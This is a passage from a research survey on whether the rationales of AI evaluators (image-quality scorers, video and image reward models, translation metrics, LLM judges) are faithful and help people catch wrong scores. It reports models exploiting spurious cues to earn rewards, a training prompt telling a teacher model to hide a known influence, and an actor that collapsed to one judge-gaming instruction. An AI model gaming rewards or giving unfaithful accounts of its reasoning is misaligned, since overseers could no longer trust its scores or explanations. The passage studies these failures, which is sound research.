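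Its most direct evidence is a comparison with a model that learned from the same photographs without reasoning. That model's PLCC and SRCC averaged 0.768 and 0.744 over seven datasets, compared with 0.806 and 0.783 for Q-Insight. *Q-Ponder* (2025) similarly reports that training on rationales of 700 to 800 tokens improved scores, most of all on unfamiliar datasets. Its comparison included training on rationales of 100 to 200 tokens and training without rationales.

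CSIQ alone accounts for more than half of the difference between Q-Insight and the model without reasoning. Q-Insight was also trained to name distortions, a task that does not appear in the description of the other model. Li and Nishida list results for a version of Q-Insight that reasons but was trained only on scores. On the six datasets that both papers cover, this version and the model without reasoning both average about 0.82 PLCC and 0.79 SRCC. Comparisons across papers are rough, but these figures suggest that training on distortions, rather than reasoning, may have produced much of the gain.

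*Of Chains and Gains* offers another explanation, which is that training removes random variation. The researchers sampled 512 scores per picture from every model. With a single score per picture, the trained models' SRCC was 0.03 to 0.46 higher than the base models'. When the researchers averaged each base model's scores for a picture, the trained models stayed well ahead on the kind of pictures used in training. On unfamiliar datasets, however, the averaged base model often matched or beat a single score from the trained model. Much of what looks like generalisation may therefore be an ability that the base model already had but used unreliably. As VisualQuality-R1 was trained, the spread of its repeated scores fell steadily on all four datasets that Wu, Zou and colleagues checked, which fits this account.

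Picking the best of many attempts did not help the base models as it can in mathematics, where one lucky attempt can solve a problem. For each k up to 512, the researchers scored the whole test set k times and estimated the highest SRCC to expect. SRCC depends on every picture in the set, and random errors on so many pictures largely cancel out, so all 512 sets of scores have similar SRCCs. Even the best of them had a lower SRCC than a single set from the trained model.

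The text may still be useful in training. *Reasoning as Representation* introduces RALI, a small model that writes nothing. The researchers trained its image encoder to represent each training picture similarly to the rationale Q-Insight had written for it. To score a new picture, RALI compares it with 250 stored reference points and takes a weighted average of their scores. With about 4% of Q-Insight's parameters, it reached an average PLCC of 0.798 and an average SRCC of 0.779, close to Q-Insight's 0.806 and 0.783. In a version of RALI that used one rationale per picture, leaving out the step that matches pictures to rationales lowered the average PLCC from 0.793 to 0.748 and the average SRCC from 0.773 to 0.727. The rationales helped the encoder learn which visual details matter, even though it used no text when scoring.

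### Cues that replace the picture

Because the reward depends only on the score, a model can earn it by using anything that predicts MOS. Li, Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this by adding cues to the prompts of 7B models while training them with the score reward. One cue was a statement that the picture came from a good or a bad source. For one model, the statement matched the picture's MOS about 90% of the time. For a control model, they shuffled the statements among the pictures so that the statements did not predict MOS. They repeated this with three other cues.

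The table shows the SRCC of the models trained with predictive cues, under four test conditions. The last column gives the average difference between the same picture's scores with the two versions of the cue.

| Cue | Matches MOS | Shuffled | Reversed | Removed | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.824 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.11 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | 0.550 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 1.36 |
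| Preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50 | 0.878 | 0.521 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 1.37 |
| Neutral sentence, eight times or once | 0.891 | 0.771 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.59 |

The control models' SRCC stayed between 0.814 and 0.825 in every arrangement. With a matching cue, the other models looked better than the controls. When the source description was reversed, the SRCC of 0.881 fell to −0.027, which means the scores had almost no correlation with picture quality. A developer who tested only with matching cues would have mistaken the higher SRCC for better judgment.

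Models even learned to use the number of times a neutral sentence appeared. When the researchers removed the source descriptions or the preliminary ratings, the models that had relied on them did worse than the controls, perhaps because relying on the cue meant they learned less from the picture.

Training with shuffled cues had the opposite effect. The base model's scores differed by 0.82 points depending on the preliminary rating, and this fell to less than 0.01 in the control model. Developers who know of a misleading cue could shuffle it during training to reduce its influence, but this won't help with unnoticed patterns in the pictures themselves. If the dark photographs in a training set happened to have low ratings for other reasons, the reward would favour giving dark photographs low scores, whatever the rationale mentioned.

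### What the three studies support together

*Reasoning as Representation* and *Of Chains and Gains* both conclude that training makes rationales more informative about quality, and Li and Nishida's text-only scores show how much of that information remains without the picture. At least for 7B models, the swap results contradict the further claim that the score comes to depend on the text instead of the picture, because training shifted the dependence toward the picture and away from the text. The attention result may still be correct, since, as Li, Zhu and colleagues point out, a model can attend to its rationale without the rationale's content determining the score.

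The evidence is narrow because all three studies mostly used Qwen2.5-VL, and the swap and transplant results include only one trained 32B model, which was trained with the score reward. A model from another family, or a larger model trained with the ranking reward, might depend more on its text. The interventions also test only how a finished model uses its rationale when it gives a score, not how writing rationales affected what the model learned.

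## Images and video: whether explanations point to real defects

The small image-quality models in the swap tests based their scores mostly on the picture rather than on their rationales, but the rationales may still describe the picture correctly. How often a model's rationales are correct depends partly on the explanations it was trained on. For evaluators of generated images and video, developers had other models write most of those explanations, because human raters usually leave only a score, a preference or a short comment.

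### Who wrote the training texts

Two of these evaluators, *GRADEO* (Mou, Xia and colleagues, 2025) and *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), score generated videos. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnifiedReward-Think, which compares two images, two videos, or two answers to a question about an image or video. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) judges generated and edited images.

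| Evaluator | Writer of the training rationales | What the writer knew about the human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| GRADEO | GPT-4o | The annotators' reasons, and possibly their scores |
| VideoScore2 | Claude Sonnet 4, with edits by GPT-5-mini | Claude had the annotators' comments but not their scores; GPT-5-mini had the final scores |
| UnifiedReward-Think | GPT-4o, then the evaluator itself | Nothing, but the developers kept only texts with the right verdict |
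| RationalRewards | Qwen3-VL-32B | Which image people preferred |

For GRADEO, annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 and gave reasons. GPT-4o received those reasons with three frames from the video, and wrote a description, an analysis and a score. If its score differed from the human score, the developers discarded the text and had GPT-4o try again. The annotators had watched the whole video, but anything GPT-4o added to their reasons could be based on only those three frames.

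VideoScore2's annotators scored each video for visual quality, match with the prompt and physical plausibility, and added comments such as "Low resolution, brightness is unstable". Claude expanded the comments into full rationales and gave its own scores. In a check of 14,853 scores, 32% of Claude's matched the human score and 52% differed by one point. VideoScore2 kept the human score if the gap was at most one point, averaged the two if it was two points, and had Claude start again if it was larger. GPT-5-mini then adjusted the rationale to fit the final score, for example by changing "slight blur" to "noticeable blur".

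This edit did not change the blur in the video. A low human score is some evidence that the blur was noticeable, but the annotator may have scored the video low because of its unstable brightness. An evaluator trained on such texts learns to choose adjectives that fit the score. A reader who takes "noticeable blur" as separate support for a low score may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

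UnifiedReward-Think avoids this problem because GPT-4o compared the images without knowing which one was preferred. The evaluator then wrote its own reasoning about a larger set of images and videos, and the developers again kept only the texts that reached the right verdict. They used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, with rewards for the verdict and the format. None of these steps checks whether the statements about an image are true, and a judge choosing between two options often reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

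### Rationales written from a known answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues produced training texts for RationalRewards by giving a teacher model a user's request, two images and a line stating which image people preferred. For each of four aspects, such as how well the image followed the request, the teacher wrote a justification, two scores and a winner. The researchers included people's preference because even strong models often disagree with people. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, chose the image people had not preferred in about a quarter of the comparisons on most of their benchmarks.

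The teacher then had to name the preferred image from the rationale, without the hint. About 72% of the rationales passed. Wang, Wei and colleagues describe this step as a filter against hallucinations. Their formula for it includes the images, but the prompt contains only the user's request and the rationale. The filter therefore tests whether the rationale is sufficient to recover the preference. It catches an invented detail, such as a sunset that isn't in the image, only if the detail points to the wrong image. Recovering the preference is also easy, because the rationale lists a winner for each aspect.

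RationalRewards also has to score single images. For these examples, the teacher received one image and, as a reference comment, the comparison it had written earlier. The prompt said the teacher could use the comment but "MUST NOT mention" it, and added, "Act as if you assess by your own judgement."

Suppose the comment was that a street lamp floats above its post. The teacher could write that the lamp floats and give the image 2.3 out of 4, but it could not write that it had noticed the lamp because of the comment. The text is unfaithful by design as an account of how the teacher reached its score, because it omits a known influence.

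The rule has a practical purpose, though. The finished evaluator works without a reference comment, so training texts with phrases such as "as the comment notes" would have taught it to cite something that doesn't exist. Wang, Wei and colleagues also wanted scores that didn't depend on the other image in the pair. Using the comment as a guide, they could turn human preferences between two images into detailed assessments of single images without paying anyone to write them.

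The method is risky when the teacher would not have found the defect without help. The evaluator then learns to report defects it may be unable to detect, and it can imitate the teacher's explanations by guessing which defects are common in similar images. Measuring the accuracy of its scores would not show how often it guesses.

The prompt for single images also asks for each score before its justification, so a justification can affect the scores for later aspects but not the score it explains. In reward hacking, an image generator learns to raise its score without making better images. Wang, Wei and colleagues say RationalRewards resists this because it has to reason before it scores. The score-first order in the prompt weakens that explanation.

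### What happens without the rationale

Training on rationales brought GRADEO's scores closer to human ratings. Averaged over seven aspects of quality, the version trained only to output scores had a rank correlation (SRCC) of 0.538 with human ratings, compared with 0.692 for the full version. The average error fell from 0.64 to 0.43 points. The test set had only 340 videos, or about 50 per aspect if they were evenly divided.

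He et al. compared versions of VideoScore2 with and without rationales, before reinforcement learning. Rationales raised performance by about eight points on each of three tests of how well the scores matched human scores, but lowered it by four and six points on two tests of predicting which video people preferred. Rationales may have narrowed the spread of the scores, as they did for LLM judges, which would make similar videos harder to tell apart.

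RationalRewards was mainly compared with a baseline that learned from the same teacher, but without the preference hint or the filter. RationalRewards predicted preferences more accurately, scoring 64.2% against 57.4% on one test of generated images and 80.1% against 62.8% on one test of edited images. These gains support the way the developers produced the rationales, but they don't isolate the effect of writing rationales, because the comparison didn't include a version trained only on preferences.

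Wang, Li and colleagues report that long reasoning made UnifiedReward-Think's verdicts more accurate, and that the trained model outperformed earlier ones even when it gave its verdict directly. Some of the benefit of learning to reason therefore remained without written reasoning. The same was true of RALI, the small image-quality model that learned from Q-Insight's rationales.

### Checking a claim against the picture

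These accuracy results don't show whether a particular claim is true. Comparing the words of a rationale with an expert's can be misleading. If the expert wrote "heavy noise in the shadows", a rationale with the phrase "heavy noise in the highlights" would match four of the five words but put the defect in the wrong part of the picture. A second model could compare the meanings instead, but without the picture it would still only be comparing two texts.

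Another approach is to find the region that a claim describes. Wang, Wei and colleagues trained a version of RationalRewards to name the regions with problems. One program, GroundingDINO, then draws a box around each region, and another, SAM, traces its outline. This shows the reader where to look, but a program asked to find "the distorted left hand" might draw a box around a normal one, so the box doesn't confirm the distortion.

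Evaluators can also inspect a region before they write about it. In *MR-IQA-2*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe two models that do this. *Zoom-IQA* (2026) zooms in on parts of the picture, and *Tool-IQA* (2026) uses a magnifier and a tool that adjusts brightness. A closer look should make claims about faint noise more reliable. Li, Lin and colleagues object that the reasoning is still judged during training mainly by the score it leads to, and that a defect can be visible without limiting the picture's overall quality.

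### Repairing the picture

Li, Lin and colleagues therefore test a rationale by acting on it. If a rationale correctly identifies what is wrong with a picture, they reason, then fixing that problem should make the picture better. Their system has three parts:

1. The actor, a model with 4 billion parameters, looks at a picture and writes what limits its quality, how to fix it, and a score.
2. The editor, an image-editing model, changes the picture according to the text.
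3. The judge, a separate model trained on human ratings, scores the original and the edited picture without reading the text.

The measure is the change in the judge's score:

Δs = s(edited picture) − s(original picture).

During training, the actor writes six outputs per picture. The reward for the reasoning is the change in the judge's score, and a separate reward for the actor's score depends on human ratings. Each reward updates only the tokens in its own part of the output. Outcome-only training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a lucky score, and separating the rewards prevents this. In one example, the trained actor recommended cropping a distracting foot out of a photograph of a dog.

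The table shows the average score change on 5,866 pictures for three actors, with two editors and two judges. For the last column, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best of the three edited versions of each picture.

| Actor | FLUX.2 editor, own judge | Mage-Flow editor, own judge | FLUX.2 editor, Q-Insight as judge | Mage-Flow editor, Q-Insight as judge | Chosen by GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 4% |
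| Q-Insight | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.14 | 14% |
| MR-IQA-2 | +0.79 | +0.47 | +0.56 | +0.38 | 81% |

Training used the FLUX.2 editor and the system's own judge. With a different editor and judge, MR-IQA-2's gain halved, but it stayed well ahead of the other actors, so it had learned more than how to exploit one editor or judge. However, all the judges were models, and Li, Lin and colleagues say future work should use independent human or human-like evaluation.

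They also trained an actor on human ratings alone. Its average SRCC with human ratings over six datasets rose from 0.645 to 0.815, but its advice became less useful. Edits based on its text lowered the judge's score by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.14 before training. The training did not reward workable edits, so the advice may have worsened even if the diagnosis did not.

RationalRewards offers similar evidence from image generation. It criticises a generated image and rewrites the user's request, and the generator tries again. On a benchmark of physically realistic editing, this raised the overall score of one generator, Flux.1 Kontext, from 41.1 to 48.1. A tool that rewrote the request without seeing the generated image raised it to 45.3. The difference suggests that the critiques contained useful information about the image, although Wang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that part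 of the benefit may come from a more detailed request.

### What a successful repair leaves open

The most serious evidence against the repair test comes from MR-IQA-2's own experiments. In one training run, the rewards applied to the whole output instead of to its separate parts. The actor ended up giving the same editing instruction for all 28,270 test pictures, apart from trivial differences in wording. The instruction concerned a dwelling, whatever the picture showed. It nevertheless raised the judge's score by 1.44 points on average, more than the 1.08 points of the final MR-IQA-2. (The gain of 0.79 in the table is close to the figure for a version trained for one epoch.)

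That actor's scores and its descriptions of what was wrong still varied from picture to picture, and the scores agreed well with human ratings. Only its instructions had collapsed, so a developer who looked at the scores, the descriptions and the average gain would have missed the problem. Testing with other editors and judges might not have revealed it either, since an instruction that makes any picture look better could work with all of them.

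The final version wrote 23,457 different instructions for 28,044 pictures, but differently worded instructions can still describe the same repair. From about a quarter of the way through training, more than 90% of its instructions included the same phrases about super-resolution and smoothing. The cause of the collapse in the other run is uncertain because the two runs also differed in the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point, and there was only one run of each kind.

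A useful control would be to edit each picture according to an instruction written for another picture:

image-specific gain = Δs with the picture's own instruction − average Δs with other pictures' instructions.

This difference should be positive for an actor that correctly identifies noise in one picture and blur in another, but it would be about zero for the collapsed actor, because all its instructions were the same.

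Even a positive image-specific gain would not show that a rationale is faithful. Removing the noise from the dark street photograph might raise the judge's score while the actor's score stayed at 2.1. MR-IQA-2 sends the edited picture only to the judge, so it doesn't test whether the actor's score would change. Sending the picture back to the actor would show whether the named defect affects the actor's score, provided the edit changed nothing else.

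Editors often change something else. In one published example, the editor turned a night sky into a blue daytime sky. If the rationale had mentioned only noise, the higher score could have come from the extra light. Increases in sharpness were also strongly associated with higher judge scores, so a false claim about colour could earn a reward if the editor sharpened the picture while changing the colour.

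A failed repair is also hard to interpret, because repair measures the diagnosis, the proposed solution and the editor's skill together. A face may be too blurred for the editor to fix, even though the rationale is right. Li, Lin and colleagues point out that an actor may correctly see why a picture is poor and still propose a bad solution.

### Why video claims are harder to check

Noise in a still picture can be checked by zooming in, but claims about flicker, jerky movement or the order of events involve several moments of a video, and an evaluator usually receives only some of the frames. VideoScore2 normally samples two frames per second, or about 4 of the 60 frames in a two-second video that runs at 30 frames per second. If a street lamp in the video pulses exactly twice a second, every sampled frame shows it at the same brightness, so the evaluator cannot see the flicker. The evaluator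 could also miss a ball passing through a wall between two sampled frames.

The training rationales have the same weakness. An annotator who watched the video could write that its brightness was unstable. Claude, which received sampled frames, could repeat this but might have had to guess when the flicker occurred. GPT-4o's examples for UnifiedReward-Think covered only images, so the evaluator wrote its first video rationales itself, and the developers selected them by verdict.

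VideoScore2's scores exactly matched the human score 50% of the time for visual quality, 44% for the match with the prompt and 39% for physical plausibility, where it improved on the best earlier model by only 0.2 points. Missing frames may contribute to the weak result on physical plausibility, but people also find it harder to judge. In two trials, annotators scored within one point of each other on 93% and 97% of the videos for visual quality, compared with 83% and 80% for physical plausibility.

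Developers could change the video to test whether an evaluator's claims about motion come from the frames. If they replace the video with a single frame repeated for its full length, remarks about flicker and jerky movement should disappear. If they reverse the frames, remarks about the order of events should change. An evaluator that still writes "brightness is unstable" about the frozen version is not basing that claim on changes in the video.

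## Computing the score from the explanation

An LLM judge often rates an answer on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. The judge generates the verdict as a separate piece of text, so it may not follow from the ratings, though readers tend to take it as a summary of them. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the verdicts follow from the ratings. Their judges compared models' answers to 500 difficult questions with those of a baseline model. For each pair, a judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse", then gave its overall verdict on the same scale.

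The researchers looked for the formula that best predicts a judge's verdicts o from its five sub-scores f₁ to f₅:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + error.

With ô for the predicted verdict and ō for the average verdict, the share of the variation that the formula explains is

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)².

They also tried a formula with squares and products of the sub-scores, and kept the higher of the two R² values, which they call schematic adherence. A judge that always used the same weighted sum would have an R² of 1. The table shows the unexplained share, 1 − R².

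| Judge | Variation in verdicts that sub-scores don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Some of this variation may be legitimate. The prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question. A judge that gave most weight to correctness in maths and to style in poetry could follow its sub-scores every time, and a single formula would still fit badly. Technical failures may also have contributed, because a program recorded "no preference" when it couldn't extract a rating from the judge's text. This happened for between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings, depending on the setting, but for only 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's, so GPT-4o-mini's 26% is the most trustworthy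 figure.

Developers can remove the discrepancy by having a program calculate the verdict instead of asking the judge for it. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe rubric judges that work this way and only mark each criterion True or False. Suppose a rubric for a medical answer gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for a warning about side effects and 2 for plain language, and subtracts 4 for recommending a dangerous combination of drugs. An answer with the right dose, plain language and the dangerous combination gets (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3, however the judge would have rated it overall.

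### Adding up translation errors

Most of the evidence about this design comes from machine translation, where human evaluators already used it. In the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scheme, professional annotators highlight each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity, but no overall score. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, explain that people who give only a score may make rushed and noisy judgments. A fixed table of penalties turns the errors into a number:

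| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The text is too garbled or unrelated to count as a translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |

Annotators mark at most five errors, choosing the most severe, so the total runs from 0 to 25.

For example, a system might translate the German sentence "Das Museum öffnete 1989 nach langer Renovierung wieder seine Türen" as "The museum opened again its doors in 1998 after a long-lasting renovation." The wrong year is a major error. "Opened again its doors" and "long-lasting renovation" are awkward but understandable, so each is a minor error. The penalty is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

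This list fits only one score, whereas a comment such as "heavy noise in the shadows" could accompany many. It also shows that the penalty is 7 rather than 2 because of the wrong year. But the weights are still somebody's choice. Five awkward phrases lower the score as much as one wrong year, and a wrong year carries the same penalty in a museum brochure as in a contract.

### Three evaluators from 2023

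Fernandes and colleagues propose AutoMQM, which prompts a language model to list the errors in a translation with their severities and categories. The prompt contains a few annotated examples and no request for a score. A program computes the score by applying the MQM penalties to the list.

In *INSTRUCTSCORE*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a longer report. The report lists up to five errors, with the type, severity, location and an explanation of each. The score adds −5 for each major error and −1 for each minor one, so the museum sentence scores −7.

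xCOMET only partly follows this design. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *XCOMET*, describe a model with two kinds of output. One labels each piece of the translation as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error, and a program calculates an error score from the labels:

error score = (25 − minor − 5 · major − 10 · critical) / 25, or 0 if the result is negative.

The museum sentence gets (25 − 7) / 25 = 0.72. The other output predicts a score directly. The model does this three times, comparing the translation with the source, with a human reference translation, and with both. The final score is a weighted average:

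final = 1/9 · source + 1/3 · reference + 1/3 · both + 2/9 · error score.

If all three predicted scores for the museum sentence were 0.60, the final score would be 0.63. Deleting the wrong year from the list would raise the error score from 0.72 to 0.92, but it would raise the final score only to 0.67, because the list determines two ninths of the final score.

Across the test translations, the larger version's predicted scores had linear correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 with its error scores. Even at 0.82, the error score leaves about a third of the variation in the predicted score unexplained (R² = 0.67). The final score had a correlation of 0.92 with the error score, partly because it includes the error score. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the two outputs agree because they share most of the network. The training data also link them, since many of the human scores that the model learned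 to predict were calculated from annotated errors.

### Which step the formula makes exact

When the score is calculated from the explanation, a user who rejects a listed major error knows that deleting it will reduce the penalty by five points. There is no such guarantee when a model writes the score itself, and models often kept the same score after researchers edited their error lists or checklists.

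The formula covers only the last step, though. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter et al., 2024) distinguishes explaining a metric's output from explaining its decision process. In its example, a metric gives a score of 0.8 to "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert" as a translation of "Things became complicated". One explanation is that "bekamen" is the wrong word for "became", and another is that "Die Dinge" has eight letters. The first is more plausible, but nothing in the text shows which one describes the metric's decision process.

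xCOMET's formula for the error score gives exactly 0.8 for one major error. If a program calculated the score from a list that contained only "bekamen", that error would be the reason for the 0.8, and the letter count could not have affected the calculation. The letter count could still have affected the score earlier, by leading the model to mark "bekamen" as an error.

Even in the last step, only some of the text affects the score. A major error lowers the score by five points, however well or badly Xu and colleagues' model explains it. The explanation also cannot have influenced the severity assigned to the error it describes, because the severity comes first in the report.

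In one of their examples, from an early version of the model, the report listed the phrase "whole family loves reading" as an addition in the translation, a major error worth five points. The calculation was correct, but the phrase was in the human reference and not in the translation.

To reduce such mistakes, Xu and colleagues sampled several reports for each translation, had GPT-4 check them, and trained the model further on the best ones. Human raters then judged 88% of the fields in the reports correct, up from 77%. Yet the scores' linear correlation with human scores barely rose, from 0.515 to 0.519. Some of the corrected fields, such as the explanations, aren't used to calculate the score. False errors and missed errors may also have partly cancelled each other out in the earlier scores.

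### How a cue can change the list

Suppose an evaluator sees the museum sentence twice, once with a label saying that a free online tool produced it and once with a label crediting a professional translator. It might produce these two lists:

| Label | Errors listed | Penalty | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free online tool | Wrong year (major), "opened again its doors" (minor), "long-lasting renovation" (minor) | 7 | 0.72 |
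| Professional translator | Year looks like a typing error (minor), "long-lasting renovation" (minor) | 2 | 0.92 |

Every listed error is real, and both scores follow exactly from their lists, so checking the arithmetic would reveal no problem. But the label, which appears in neither list, changed the severity of one error and removed another. Someone who checked the second list against the translation might object to the lenient treatment of the year, but would have to find the missing error unaided. The label's influence can be detected only by swapping the labels and comparing the lists.

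A model could also form an overall impression first and then list enough errors to justify it. Consistent with this, Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the five criteria in one setting, as would happen if judges had applied a general impression to all of them. The correlations may also be high because better answers really are better in most respects. But if the sub-scores do reflect one impression, their total reflects it too, even though the addition is exact.

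When Feuer and colleagues had the judge rate each criterion in a separate prompt, without access to the other ratings, the scores changed greatly, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A total calculated from such ratings can therefore depend on how the developer prompted for them.

One way to test whether findings come from the item is to plant a known error in it. Guerreiro and colleagues took English texts in which xCOMET had found no errors and damaged them, so any error it then reported had to result from the damage. For texts originally in Chinese, the larger version reported no error in 0.2% of cases with a changed negation, 3% with a changed number, 7% with a changed name, 11% with added text and 17% with some words replaced. xCOMET's findings therefore depend on the text, although these figures don't show whether it marked the right words. The opposite test would leave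 the text unchanged and add a remark that an earlier reviewer had given it a low score. If the evaluator then listed more errors, the suggested score would have influenced the list.

### Current models list different errors

By October 2026, language models could match professional annotators at finding translation errors. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on 600 English-to-Russian translations that professional linguists had annotated. The best system, which merges error reports from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of 52 out of 100 against the experts' annotations, compared with 45.5 for the experts against each other. F1 combines the share of expert-marked errors that an evaluator finds with the share of its reported errors that the experts had also marked.

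The scores calculated from these lists were less impressive. For pairs of translations of the same text, the scores favoured the same translation as the experts' annotations in 69% of cases, compared with 75% for another expert. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone also reached 75%, despite a lower F1 of 48. There were only 300 pairs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. But finding errors and scoring translations are different skills, partly because the score depends heavily on severity. The experts rated severity from 1 to 5, and the conversion to MQM counts 2 and 3 as minor and 4 and 5 as major. An evaluator that finds the right error but rates it 3 instead of 4 takes off one point instead of five.

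The table shows the average number of errors each evaluator listed per translation, leaving out trivial ones. All the models had the same prompt. The last column gives the total points for these averages, at 1 point per minor error and 5 per major error, without MQM's limit of five errors.

| Evaluator | Errors listed | Of these, major | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.3 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
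| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0 | 6.1 | 36.4 |

The same translations would thus get very different penalties, even though each penalty would be calculated correctly. An evaluator that lists too many errors for every translation may still rank translations well, but its scores mean little when compared with another evaluator's.

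The errors an evaluator lists for a translation also depend on what else is in the prompt, and a reader of the list can't see that dependence. With the same short instructions, GPT-5.2 found 26.5% of the expert-marked errors without examples and 42% with two carefully chosen ones, while the share of its listed errors that matched the experts' barely changed. Showing Gemini 3 Flash two translations together instead of one at a time lowered the share of errors it found from 39% to 32.5%. It also made the model better at choosing between the two (73% against 68%), so the change in the list was partly an improvement. The order of the two translations made no significant difference.

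### The cost in accuracy

xCOMET allows the most direct measurement of the cost, because the same model produces the final score and the error score. The table gives averages over three language pairs. The system comparison shows how often the evaluator correctly identifies the better of two translation systems from their average scores.

| Version | Correlation with human scores, final score | Correlation, error score alone | System comparisons, final score | System comparisons, error score alone |
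|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 billion parameters | 0.607 | 0.514 | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| 10.7 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.525 | 81.9% | 81.0% |

For single sentences, using only the list lowers the correlation noticeably. This may be partly because the error score is coarse, as every translation without a listed error gets exactly 1. The loss almost disappears when developers average over many sentences to compare systems.

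AutoMQM shows that calculating the score can also improve it. With PaLM-2 Unicorn, the larger of two models, calculated scores correlated better with human scores than the scores the model gave directly, at 0.432 against 0.401 for English to German and 0.442 against 0.349 for Chinese to English. With the smaller model, calculated scores did worse than direct ones on the first pair and better on the second. The comparison somewhat favours the calculated scores, because they came from the best-performing sets of examples, while the direct scores used no examples. That could explain the small gain for English to German, but the gain for Chinese to English is probably too large to explain this way, because most sets of examples came within 0.05 of the best.

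The two results differ mainly in the predicted scores that the calculated score is compared with. xCOMET was trained to predict scores on about a million human ratings. PaLM-2 only had a prompt, and although it could choose any number from 0 to 100, it nearly always gave one of a few, such as 50, 90 or 95. When Fernandes and colleagues added one example with a score of 79, a number the model had never given before, 79 became its most common answer in that test. Asking the model for errors avoided this copying and produced scores spread more like those of human annotators.

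The error lists may be poor even when the scores calculated from them are accurate. In English-to-German translation, people had marked only about 18% of the words that Unicorn marked as errors, though Unicorn covered 63% of the words in major errors. It tended to mark about five words where people marked two. A user could trust such a score as a rough measure of quality and still waste time on the listed errors.

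Developers who keep a separately predicted score can argue that it catches errors the list omits. Suppose xCOMET missed the wrong year in the museum sentence and listed only the two awkward phrases, giving an error score of 0.92. The predicted scores might still be 0.60, because the network can respond to a mismatch that it fails to label. The final score would then be 0.67, which is closer to the 0.72 that a complete list would give. The higher correlation of xCOMET's final score suggests that the predicted scores do add such information.

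But the list then doesn't explain the 0.67, which is the problem the design was meant to solve. Showing both numbers would preserve the extra information and keep the discrepancy visible. A reviewer who saw 0.92 from the listed errors and 0.60 from the direct prediction would know to check the sentence again. The gap could mean that the list missed an error, or that something irrelevant, such as a label naming the translator, lowered the prediction.

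## Whether explanations help people catch wrong scores

A reviewer who sees that a translation scored 0.92 based on the listed errors but 0.60 by direct prediction knows to check it again. Most evaluators give only one score and one rationale, so the reviewer has to judge from the rationale whether the score is wrong. There are reasonable arguments both that a rationale makes this easier and that it makes it harder.

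### Why a rationale might help or mislead

A rationale may improve people's judgments even if it isn't faithful, because it can direct them to a specific claim to check. Given the rationale "the summary gives the wrong year for the merger", a reader can go straight to the year, which usually takes less work than finding the mistake unaided. If the claim is true, the reader has learned of a real mistake, even if the evaluator gave the low score for some other reason.

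The opposing argument is that checking still takes effort, so many readers will judge a rationale by how convincing it sounds. Language models write fluent rationales for wrong scores as well as right ones. If readers can't tell the two apart, rationales will make them trust both kinds of score more, and they will accept wrong scores they would have caught on their own.

Both effects can occur together. Suppose the evaluator is right about a share p of the items, and its rationales raise readers' accuracy by g on those items and lower it by l on the rest. Then

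change in accuracy = p · g − (1 − p) · l.

If an evaluator is right 90% of the time, and its explanations raise readers' accuracy by 5 points on right scores but lower it by 30 points on wrong ones, readers' overall accuracy rises by 1.5 points (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30). Readers would be slightly more accurate overall but catch far fewer of the wrong scores. An experiment therefore has to report results for right and wrong scores separately.

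### Flaws found with a critic's help

The best evidence that checkable claims help comes from experiments with critics, models that point out flaws in an answer. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people list the flaws in summaries of long passages. People who also saw eight critiques from a language model listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

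Some of the extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of all the criticisms valid when people had the critiques and 73% when they didn't. People made more criticisms with the critiques, so they also made more invalid ones. The figures imply about 0.34 more valid criticisms per summary and 0.16 more invalid ones.

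McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to criticise code. Experienced contractors reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Those who started from a draft review by CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems than those working without it, but they also reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT alone was about as thorough as the contractors it helped but raised more false alarms, so the contractors contributed mainly by deleting bad criticisms.

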